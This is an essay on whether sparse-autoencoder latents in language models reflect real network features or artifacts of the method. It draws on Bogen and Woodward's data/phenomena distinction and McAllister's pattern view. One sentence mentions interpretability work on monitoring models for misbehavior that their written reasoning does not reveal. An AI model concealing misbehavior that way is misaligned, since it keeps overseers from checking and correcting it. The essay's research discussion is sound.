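# Data, phenomena and artifacts: do sparse-autoencoder features belong to the network or to the method?

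## Sparse autoencoders and the question of whose features they find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms humans can follow. It produces a long list of units, many of which seem to stand for something recognizable, such as a famous bridge, sarcasm or an error in code. The list changes when researchers change the tool's settings or retrain it from a different random start, so it is unclear how much of the list describes the large network and how much comes from the small one.

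Philosophers of science debated similar questions long before they came up for neural networks. James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished the data an investigation produces from the phenomena those data are evidence for, and Ian Hacking held that experimenters often create the effects they study. To apply either view to sparse autoencoders, we need to know something about what they compute and why people expected them to work.

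### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the activation. The main channel between layers is the residual stream. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it takes little compute to run, each residual stream vector has 768 entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as rich in information about a model's computations but "opaque to a human reader".

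Layers also contain neurons, units that each output a single number, and the field began by interpreting them one at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that early work found neurons that closely matched recognizable concepts, but that polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, complicated this approach. The best-known example is an image model's neuron that became active for car fronts as well as for cats' faces (Cammarata, 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*).

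One response was to stop looking for concepts in single numbers and to look for them in directions, that is, in patterns spread over all the entries of the vector. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

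where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, each $w_j$ is a fixed direction, and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how far some property, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, holds of the input. A feature, in the strict sense, is a property that the network itself represents in this way or some other.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles, and a language model could plausibly use far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A simple readout takes a positive $h$ to mean that the first feature is on and a negative $h$ to mean that the second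 is. It fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. But a purely linear readout, which has no step that cuts off negative values, captures at most half the variance, however rare the features are.

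Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts five features in a plane as the corners of a regular pentagon. When a feature and its neighbor are both on at strength 1, reading along the feature's own direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. Interference is much less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

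The first evidence that networks do this came from very small ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on artificial features and found that the networks arranged the feature directions into triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. They thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. The assumption that each feature has one direction has also needed some loosening. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on features with a more complicated geometry than a single line.

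### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, it makes sense to try to recover that set from a great many activations. Statisticians and neuroscientists already had a method for problems of this form, called sparse dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder approximates it with less computation.

The autoencoder takes an activation $x$ and turns it into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. This is the encoder's job:

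$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b^{\text{enc}}$ hold weights that training adjusts. In the original design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result $f(x)$ is the sparse code. Each of its entries belongs to one latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

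$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent contributes when it is active. All the decoder directions together make up the dictionary, and the researcher decides before training how many there will be. Training lowers the average, over many activations, of a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

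The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$. This version of the penalty, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by making the values smaller and the directions longer, with no change in the reconstruction.

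Suppose, for example, that a network with two-entry activations stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The autoencoder has three latents with these vectors as both encoder weights and decoder directions, no biases, and $\lambda = 0.1$. If only the first feature is on, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negatives to zero, and the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), which matches the activation perfectly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2. If the second feature is also on, at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1.5, 0), giving a squared error of about 0.75 and a penalty of 0.15. The second feature is missing from the code, even though the network is storing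 it and the dictionary contains its direction.

The example is also unrealistic because it starts from the right answer. In real training the weights start out random, and the loss favors any dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately from a few weakly active latents, whether or not those latents match concepts or the network's features. Treating such a dictionary as the network's features assumes that the superposition picture is true of the network and that the features are sparse in roughly the way the penalty assumes. Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between recovering feature values accurately and identifying the feature directions. In a toy model a researcher can compare the learned directions with the real ones, but the features of a trained language model are usually unknown.

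Designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. The ReLU design penalizes the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm), which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each input, whether the input is simple or complicated. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and penalize the number of active latents.

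Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But about 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

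Templeton and colleagues call the units of their autoencoder "features", and many other papers do the same. The term is convenient, but it assumes that the units correspond to features of the network, which is the point in dispute. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features of the network from latents, the learned units of the autoencoder. This distinction is worth keeping strictly, because the claim that a latent corresponds to a feature of the network needs evidence.

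### Matching latents and giving them names

Much of that evidence comes from training more than one autoencoder and checking whether the same latents turn up. Latents have no fixed order, so number 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with number 500 in another, and researchers have to match them by their decoder directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

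Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For each latent, the researcher finds the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary, and counts a match if it passes a threshold, commonly 0.7. Leask and colleagues show a pair from two GPT-2 dictionaries with a similarity of 0.99, and both latents respond strongly to the same text. Researchers can also compare when two latents are active, but this takes more computing. In Leask and colleagues' data, the two measures agree closely once the cosine similarity is above 0.5.

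A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But the matched directions can still be about 45 degrees apart, in which case each captures only about half of the other's squared length. The field also has no fixed threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and chose both values by exploratory analysis. The percentage of latents reported to "reappear" in another dictionary therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

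Researchers name latents in a separate step after training. They collect passages that activate a latent, then either read them or ask a language model for a short description. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a latent to varying degrees and asked for an explanation consistent with the pattern. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well a description fitted the activating text, from 0 for completely irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

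A good score shows that the description fits the passages but not, as Shi and colleagues point out, that the network uses the direction. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues also changed the values of latents by hand and checked whether the model's output shifted to match the label.

### The hope for a complete list

In the early days of the method, some researchers hoped for much more than useful labels. According to Leask and colleagues, the conjecture that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's "true features" comes from a 2023 Anthropic paper by Trenton Bricken and others. They make this hope precise by defining canonical units of analysis, which must be unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set includes every feature needed to explain the network) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their comparison of dictionaries of different sizes led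 them to doubt that sparse autoencoders find such units, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2024 that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations faithfully.

The large laboratories have since shifted their effort to other work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully "by decomposing them into interpretable components", but a complete account has proven difficult. The team now favors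 work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior that their written reasoning does not reveal. Tools that translate activations into text have become more prominent. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words.

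Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency: models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and recent incidents needed investigating. A laboratory can also give up on a complete list of features because making one takes a lot of time and resources, whether or not canonical units exist. Giving up on the list therefore doesn't show that networks have no features to find.

Some researchers now doubt that learning a dictionary of features was necessary. Cammarata, who took part in the early work on image models and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, and objects that a sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers end up studying in place of the original. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative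 side of a neuron's range) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

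These results weaken the argument that neurons are too tangled to study, but they don't rule out superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that superposition is overlap between feature directions, which is separate from how tidy individual neurons look. Neurons in all of a model's layers write into one residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their contributions must overlap there even if every neuron has a single clear function. Cammarata also grants that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing". Neurons still have an advantage over latents because they are parts of the network and can be studied without training a second model to find them.

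It is unclear whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet or to the method that found it. Text about the bridge activates the latent, and turning it up changes what the model writes. Both are facts about the model, but they don't establish that it has a unit with exactly those borders, covering this bridge rather than, for example, tourist attractions in general, for which the one-million-latent dictionary has a latent. The borders could instead result from using 34 million latents, a particular sparsity penalty and one set of random starting weights. The same question applies to the other features that sparse autoencoders report.

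## Bogen and Woodward on data and phenomena

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the melting of lead at 327 degrees Celsius as an example of a law about observable things. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) begin by objecting that nobody observes the melting point itself. An experimenter who melts some lead observes a thermometer reading, which varies slightly from one try to the next. Experimenters estimate the melting point from these readings, and it need not equal any of them.

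Bogen and Woodward argue against the widely held view that scientific theories predict and explain what we observe. The logical positivists, who held an early version of this view, tied observation closely to the senses. Many of their critics kept the view but broadened the meaning of "observe" to include electrons and the inside of the sun. Bogen and Woodward argue instead that scientists observe data, use the data as evidence for phenomena, and build theories to explain the phenomena.

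### From thermometer readings to a melting point

One standard way to measure a melting point is to put powdered metal in a very thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes color. There is always a small gap between the metal and the sensor, and the observer always notices the change a little early or late. Suppose that a chemist does this five times with the same sample of lead and reads 327.1, 327.9, 327.4, 327.7 and 327.4 degrees. The mean and its standard error are

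$$\bar{x} = \frac{327.1 + 327.9 + 327.4 + 327.7 + 327.4}{5} = 327.5, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.31}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.14$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the readings and $n$ is their number. The chemist reports that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.14 degrees. None of the five readings was 327.5, and no reading has a standard error. The report is about lead.

The step from the readings to the report depends on assumptions about error. Many small causes disturb each reading, and the chemist doesn't know what most of them are. According to Bogen and Woodward, one has to assume that these causes act independently, are roughly equal in size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. If so, the readings will scatter around the true value in roughly a bell curve, and their mean will be a good estimate of it. An interval of one standard error on either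 side of a five-reading mean will then contain the true value about 63% of the time.

The chemist must also assume that there is no systematic error, which would push every reading the same way. According to an old circular from the US Bureau of Standards, impurities may lower a metal's melting point by 1 or 2 degrees. If the sample is impure enough to lower each reading by 1.5 degrees, the mean drops to 326.0 and the standard error is still 0.14. A thousand more readings of the same sample would make the standard error tiny but leave the mean about 1.5 degrees too low. The chemist would have to change something to find the error, for instance by melting lead from another supplier.

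A theory of how atoms bond in metals might explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why a chemist's second reading was 327.9, because that also depended on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and how quickly the chemist read the thermometer. Bogen and Woodward add that deciding whether to believe the chemist requires knowledge of statistics and sources of error, and that philosophers' disputes about what we really perceive don't help.

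### Two experiments on neutral currents

The main scientific example in the 1988 paper is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973. The weak force, one of the four fundamental forces, causes some kinds of radioactive decay. According to the dominant model of the 1960s, particles interact through this force only by exchanging an electrically charged particle, the W. A newer theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which unified the weak force with electromagnetism, predicted that particles also interact by exchanging a neutral particle, the Z. These interactions are called neutral currents.

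At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, experimenters fired a beam of neutrinos into a bubble chamber called Gargamelle. Charged particles leave visible tracks in the chamber's liquid, but neutrinos have no charge and leave none. When a neutrino hits a proton or neutron, the collision produces a short shower of tracks. If the two exchange a W boson, the neutrino turns into a muon, which adds a long straight track. If they exchange a Z boson, a neutrino comes out and leaves no track. To find Z exchanges, the experimenters looked for showers without a muon. They took about 290,000 photographs and considered roughly 100 candidates.

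Stray neutrons could produce the same picture. Neutrinos hitting the equipment around the chamber knocked out an unknown number of neutrons, which also leave no track, and a neutron that entered the liquid and struck a nucleus could set off a shower with no muon. The experimenters couldn't calculate how often this happened, because there was no adequate theory of how such particles travel through matter. They estimated the most that neutrons could contribute by several rough methods, and the estimates agreed well enough to persuade many of them that neutrons were not producing all the candidates. The candidates were also spread fairly evenly through the chamber, whereas neutrons should interact mostly near its walls.

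A group at the National Accelerator Laboratory (NAL, now Fermilab) in Illinois ran its own neutrino experiment with electronic detectors. Its data were records of electrical discharges. In the crucial run, the group interpreted 8 of about 330 records as neutral currents.

The American group had more trouble than one would think from these numbers, and changed its mind twice (Woodward 1989, *Data and Phenomena*). The front part of its apparatus detected showers and the rear part detected muons. A muon that flew off at a wide angle would miss the rear detector, so an ordinary interaction would look like a neutral current. The group simulated how often this happened and concluded that these misses could not account for everything they had seen. But several members distrusted the simulations. To catch more muons, the group moved the rear detector closer and replaced four feet of iron shielding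 with 13 inches of steel.

The neutral currents seemed to disappear, and many in the group decided that they did not exist. This alarmed the physicists at CERN, who had already announced the discovery. In fact, other particles from the showers were getting through the thinner shield, and the rear detector was registering them as muons. The group eventually worked this out and agreed with CERN. The change of shielding had greatly altered the data but had not affected the neutral currents.

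### How data differ from phenomena

Woodward describes data, to a rough approximation, as what a recording device registers in a form that people can perceive and inspect. Photographs from Gargamelle and reaction times in a psychology experiment are data. Phenomena are relatively stable and general features of the world, such as neutral currents, the melting point of lead, or the tendency to remember the last items on a list best.

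Data and phenomena have different kinds of causes. How a Gargamelle photograph looked depended on the neutrino beam, the shielding, the size of the chamber, the liquid inside it and the timing of the camera, as well as on whatever interaction had taken place. Few of these causes were connected, and they came together only because the experimenters went to great trouble to arrange it. A phenomenon, by contrast, results from a manageably small number of factors. A neutral current requires only that two particles of the right kind meet and exchange a Z boson.

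A phenomenon can occur in many places because its causes are few and general, but data usually cannot occur outside the set-up that produces them. Neutral currents, for example, occur in many kinds of radioactive decay without a laboratory, while bubble chamber photographs require a bubble chamber. Scientists can therefore detect one phenomenon through several procedures that produce quite different data, as they did at CERN and NAL. When an experimenter replicates an earlier result with better equipment, the new data may look nothing like the old, but we can still call the work a replication because both experiments are meant to detect the same phenomenon.

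Bogen and Woodward hold that people can usually observe data but usually have to infer phenomena. They reject the idea that a trained physicist sees neutrinos when looking at a detector's screen. The neutrinos are among the causes of the flashes on the screen, but seeing an effect is not seeing its cause. They point out that we can't see someone's grandfather by looking at that person, however much we know about the family. Bogen (2009) returns to this theme in *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, arguing against empiricists who want scientists to commit themselves only to what registers on the senses or on equipment.

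These contrasts are between typical cases, and Bogen and Woodward accept that there are borderline ones. They also decline to say what sort of thing a phenomenon is. Some are objects, others are events, processes or states, and a few, such as the melting point of lead, fit none of the traditional categories. Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, finds the distinction intuitively plausible but complains that it is not exactly clear how to understand it.

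Bogen and Woodward write that phenomena belong "to the natural order itself", and not just to the way we talk about it. James McAllister disputes this in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, where he argues that phenomena are patterns that investigators pick out in data. Hacking holds that physicists manufacture most of the phenomena they study, but Bogen and Woodward think this is truer of data.

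### Why theories explain phenomena and not data

Their argument for the main thesis has roughly the following steps:

1. A good theoretical explanation shows in detail how the thing explained depends on the factors that the theory names, and it brings many different cases under a few principles.
2. An item of data results from many unrelated causes, most of them peculiar to one set-up, and scientists often cannot measure those causes or work out how they combined.
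3. So scientists can seldom derive an item of data in detail, and when they can, the derivation will not carry over to data from other set-ups.
4. A phenomenon results from a few factors that recur in many situations.
5. So theories typically explain phenomena and not data.

The first step relies on a demanding standard of explanation. Saying that gases behave as they do because of their molecules is true but explains very little. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained much more by starting from assumptions about how molecules move and collide and deriving an approximation to the law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Nobody could derive a Gargamelle photograph in this way. Even a physicist who did would need a new derivation for the discharge records in Illinois, because most of the causes would be different.

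Bogen and Woodward allow that "explain" also has a weaker sense, in which a neutral current explains a photograph if it was one of the causes, even if we know almost nothing about the other causes. But an explanation in this sense is easy to find, and it isn't what physicists wanted from the theory of Weinberg and Salam.

Bogen and Woodward write that what matters most about phenomena is their role in explanation and prediction, but they also characterize phenomena by their few causes and their stability across set-ups. This second characterization keeps step 5 from being true by definition, as it would be if a phenomenon were simply whatever theories explain. We can therefore check against the history of science whether theories explain things of that kind and do not explain data. Bogen and Woodward concede, for example, that early astronomers did try to predict what people would see in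 the sky.

Their thesis changes what it means for a theory to fit the evidence. The empiricist Bas van Fraassen held that accepting a theory means believing only that it fits what people can observe. Bogen and Woodward reply that a theory of metals would then have to fit the chemist's scattered readings, errors included, when it only has to fit the melting point. Scientists remove as much noise as they can before they use a theory to explain anything.

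More recent critics find steps 2 and 3 too pessimistic. *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* draws on artificial intelligence in science to argue that researchers routinely infer models from data and use them to predict data, and that some of these models can do the work of a theory. This is a good reply to the view that data are too messy to predict, but it has less force against a claim about explanation. A model fitted to one chemist's readings might predict the next reading very well because it reproduces the quirks of that chemist's thermometer, and it would then be a poor guide to lead. The same problem arises for a sparse autoencoder with a low reconstruction error.

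### A test for artifacts

In a footnote, Bogen and Woodward say that scientists should suspect a supposed phenomenon is an artifact if it seems to be detectable only from one very specialized body of data, or if its characteristics vary greatly with the details of the detection procedure.

Their example is research on the frontal lobes of the brain. Brenda Milner studied patients who had lost frontal tissue in surgery, and Hans-Lukas Teuber studied patients with gunshot wounds. Both gave their patients tests, such as sorting cards by a rule. Milner concluded that frontal damage makes it harder to give up a strategy that isn't working, and Teuber concluded that it disturbs the coordination of movement and sensation. If either had found a real function of the frontal lobes, its loss should also show in other tests and in the patients' everyday behavior. A deficit that appeared only in card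 sorting might depend more on the particular demands of that test than on what the frontal lobes do.

Woodward has an example that is closer to a method that always returns an answer. Political scientists had collected an enormous amount of survey data on voters' attitudes, but the answers often shifted with small changes in the wording or order of the questions, and many people's answers to the same question showed little correlation over four or eight years. Philip Converse suggested that on some issues the public divides into a smaller group with real attitudes, who give nearly the same answers each time, and a much larger group with none, who answer almost at random because the interviewer expects an answer. The survey records both groups' answers in the same form, so the difference appears only when someone repeats the survey.

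The test gives grounds for suspicion, but the suspicion can be wrong. Neutral currents looked like an artifact for a time because they appeared behind four feet of iron but not behind 13 inches of steel. The second arrangement was at fault. When two procedures disagree, the supposed phenomenon may not be real, or one procedure may be bad at detecting it, and only further work on the procedures can settle which.

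Agreement between procedures is evidence for a phenomenon because, although any one apparatus may have a hidden fault, it would be surprising if different faults in different kinds of apparatus all mimicked the same phenomenon. As Woodward says, this argument from coincidence depends on knowing that the instruments work on different physical principles and that the same confounding factor is unlikely to affect them all in the same way. For example, two thermometers from the same faulty batch will agree, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the reading is correct.

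Woodward adds that a real phenomenon should become easier to detect as methods improve. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves from the vibrations of large metal bars. He worked on the apparatus for years, but the signal never rose clearly above the noise, and other groups with more sensitive equipment found nothing. Weber also reported evidence of the waves in another group's data, but there should have been only noise there, because of a misunderstanding about how the two sets of recordings lined up in time. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, using much more sensitive instruments, but this didn't validate Weber's data, since a phenomenon can be real even when a particular method meant to detect it is picking up something else.

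### Trusting data without explaining them

Bogen and Woodward argue that scientists can be justified in trusting data they can't explain. They accept that if a photograph is evidence for a neutral current, then a neutral current must have been among its causes. But they deny that anyone has to be able to trace how the neutral current produced the photograph, and they support this with cases in which scientists established by other means that their data were reliable.

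One of these is the control of confounding factors, which are causes that can imitate or obscure the phenomenon. The experimenters at CERN only had to show that the neutron background was too small to produce all the candidates. They never explained the background, and they did not need to decide whether any single photograph was due to a neutron. Other experimenters design the apparatus to avoid the problem. To count neutrinos from the sun, Ray Davis put a vat of cleaning fluid about a mile underground, where rock blocks most of the cosmic rays that would have produced false signals. Correcting for those rays at the surface would have been practically impossible, even for someone who understood them perfectly in principle.

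Davis's experiment also illustrates calibration, which means checking an instrument on a case where the answer is known. A neutrino that struck a chlorine atom in the fluid could turn it into radioactive argon, and Davis periodically flushed out the argon and measured its radioactivity. Critics worried that some of the argon atoms were staying in the vat, so Davis released a known number into it, about as many as the neutrinos were expected to produce, and recovered them with the expected efficiency. For sparse autoencoders, toy models provide the known case.

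The argument from coincidence explains why replication matters. In 1974 Samuel Ting's group at Brookhaven had strong signs of a new particle with an energy of 3.1 billion electron volts, but Ting held back the announcement to check for artifacts. When a group at Stanford found a peak at the same energy with a different kind of accelerator, both groups announced their results at once. Priority was certainly part of the motive, as Woodward says, but each group also had good reason to be more confident than before.

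Scientists can also test an instrument by changing what goes into it. In the 1920s, physicists in Vienna claimed that carbon atoms give off protons when alpha particles hit them. Observers counted the protons by watching through a microscope for tiny flashes on a screen. James Chadwick visited from Cambridge and removed the source of the particles without telling the observers, who went on reporting flashes. He didn't need a theory of human vision to show that the counts were unreliable. Similar tests gave biologists good reason to trust microscopes before Ernst Abbe worked out in 1873 how the image forms. They could check whether a structure appeared with different stains and whether it moved when they prodded it.

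Data reduction, which means cutting a mass of records down to the few that matter, can be done without explaining the records. The people who first sorted bubble chamber photographs often had no training in physics and had just learned to recognize certain patterns. Experimenters measured how often these workers made mistakes and organized the sorting accordingly, without asking them to explain the tracks.

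Together, these cases make a strong reply, because they show that scientists can trust an instrument's results without a detailed explanation of how it produces them. The bubble chamber is perhaps the best example. Physicists used it from the mid-1950s, although its inventor, Donald Glaser, was wrong about how the bubbles form, and a correct detailed theory came only in 1958. A detailed explanation is also not enough, since an optician may be able to explain exactly why a broken microscope distorts its image. Theory still matters, though. Woodward grants that a large enough mistake about how an instrument works can undermine its results, and every check described here relies on assumptions, such as that the argon Davis released behaves like the argon that neutrinos produce.

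By the same reasoning, Bogen and Woodward argue that skeptics of parapsychology do not have to give a unified explanation of experiments that seem to show telepathy, as its defenders have demanded. It is enough for skeptics to point out that the experiments did not rule out fraud, unconscious cues or chance, and that the effects get weaker as the controls get stricter. A theory has nothing to explain until someone has reliable evidence of a phenomenon.

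### How far theory enters

Bogen and Woodward say that scientists can establish the reliability of data largely without the theory that the phenomenon will later support or refute. Otherwise the test would risk being circular, because scientists would be relying on the theory to justify the evidence for it. The philosopher Samuel Schindler argues that scientific practice doesn't work this way. One of his cases is Bogen and Woodward's own example of the neutral current experiments, where, on his reading, the theory under test could be critical to deciding whether the data were reliable. His other case is the discovery of magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, which geologists came to see as evidence that the floor is spreading. Scientists there could ignore data that seemed irrelevant from their theoretical point of view.

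Philosophers had long discussed "theory-laden" observation, the idea that what people believe affects what they see. Bogen and Woodward answered that hardly anyone claims to see phenomena such as neutral currents. Schindler thinks theory influences which data scientists use and trust much more strongly than it influences perception, and that Bogen and Woodward's account of data and phenomena cannot accommodate this influence.

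Bogen and Woodward's own papers support this. They report that the simulations at CERN were meant to rule out two possibilities, that neutrons had produced all the candidates and that the ratio of neutral to charged currents differed significantly from the one predicted by Weinberg and Salam's theory. The group in Illinois knew that CERN was about to announce a discovery when it first decided that it had found neutral currents too. Woodward also describes a later CERN experiment that detected the W particle. The collisions produced far too many events to record, so the physicists built the detector to keep only those with features they expected from a decaying W.

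But the story of the shielding suggests that agreement with theory did not decide whether the data were reliable. When the signal disappeared, many members of the Illinois group concluded that neutral currents did not exist, although the theory predicted them and CERN had announced them. They changed their minds again largely because of what they learned about particles leaking through 13 inches of steel. Davis's experiment is stronger evidence. It detected only about a third of the neutrinos that theories of the sun predicted, and physicists eventually changed their theory of neutrinos and kept the measurement. If agreement with theory had been the test, they would have rejected Davis's result.

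Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restates the distinction and defends it against several critics. Schindler's cases do little to weaken the claim that theories explain phenomena and not data, because physicists can use a theory to decide where to look even if it explains none of the photographs they take there. Woodward had already written in 1989 that knowledge of theory goes into the design of experiments, and that anyone searching for a rare phenomenon has to look where it seems most likely to turn up. The cases do more to weaken the claim that scientists judge reliability independently of the theory they are testing. That claim seems to hold in some experiments but not others, so one has to look at what each experiment's checks assumed. A detector that keeps only the kinds of events its designers expected can still find none, so the theory can still be refuted. But it will miss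 events they did not expect, and nobody can check the discarded events later.

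## Whether phenomena are patterns that investigators choose

Schindler's criticism concerns which data scientists use and trust. James McAllister goes further and argues that even when everyone agrees on the data, the data don't determine which phenomenon they are evidence for, so investigators have to decide. If he is right, phenomena don't belong to the natural order in the way Bogen and Woodward believe.

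McAllister starts from Woodward's 1989 description of detecting a phenomenon as identifying "a relatively stable and invariant pattern" in noisy data, one that is not just an artifact of the detection technique or the local environment. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, McAllister takes this to mean that each phenomenon corresponds to some pattern in data, and asks which patterns qualify.

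### One series of readings, two patterns

For McAllister, a pattern is any series that one can subtract from the data, item by item, and the noise is whatever remains. In the notation of McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*,

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x) = B(x) + R_B(x) = \dots$$

where $E$ is the data set, $A$ and $B$ are patterns, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the remainders. "Noise" in this sense doesn't imply that anyone made an error. It is only the difference between the pattern and the data.

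The chemist's five readings of the melting point of lead, in the order in which the chemist took them, divide in at least these two ways:

| Reading | Data (°C) | Pattern A | Remainder | Pattern B | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 327.1 | 327.5 | −0.4 | 327.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 327.9 | 327.5 | +0.4 | 327.8 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 327.4 | 327.5 | −0.1 | 327.3 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 327.7 | 327.5 | +0.2 | 327.8 | −0.1 |
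| 5 | 327.4 | 327.5 | −0.1 | 327.3 | +0.1 |

Pattern A is constant, and pattern B alternates between two values. B is more complicated but fits better, with squared remainders that add up to 0.08, against 0.38 for A. Investigators can also use either pattern to predict new readings. If the sixth reading is 327.7, A's prediction is off by 0.2 and B's by 0.1, and each error is smaller than that pattern's typical remainder so far.

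The definition does not require a pattern to look sensible. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is also a pattern in these data, with remainders of 326.1, 325.9, 324.4, 323.7 and 322.4.

McAllister argues that Bogen and Woodward cannot say which patterns correspond to phenomena. Requiring patterns to be stable or simple doesn't exclude enough of them, because infinitely many patterns have any such property. A limit on noise would exclude more, but a limit of zero leaves only the data themselves, and any other limit would be the investigators' choice. Bogen and Woodward also cannot define phenomena as the patterns that theories explain, because their claim that theories explain phenomena would then be true by definition.

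In 1997 McAllister concluded that the world produces the data, but investigators determine which phenomena there are by applying the label "phenomenon" to whichever patterns they want to study. One scientist may study the near-constancy of lead's melting point while another studies how it varies with air pressure. Kepler and Newton studied the same planetary motions, but Kepler's phenomenon was an ellipse with a certain amount of noise, and Newton's was a slightly different curve with less noise.

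In a later paper, *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, McAllister (2009) argues that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world, and that the world therefore contains all possible structures. He calls such a world "radically polymorphous" and denies that his view is relativist, because all the structures are there for every observer. Changes in research interests affect only which structures are called "phenomena".

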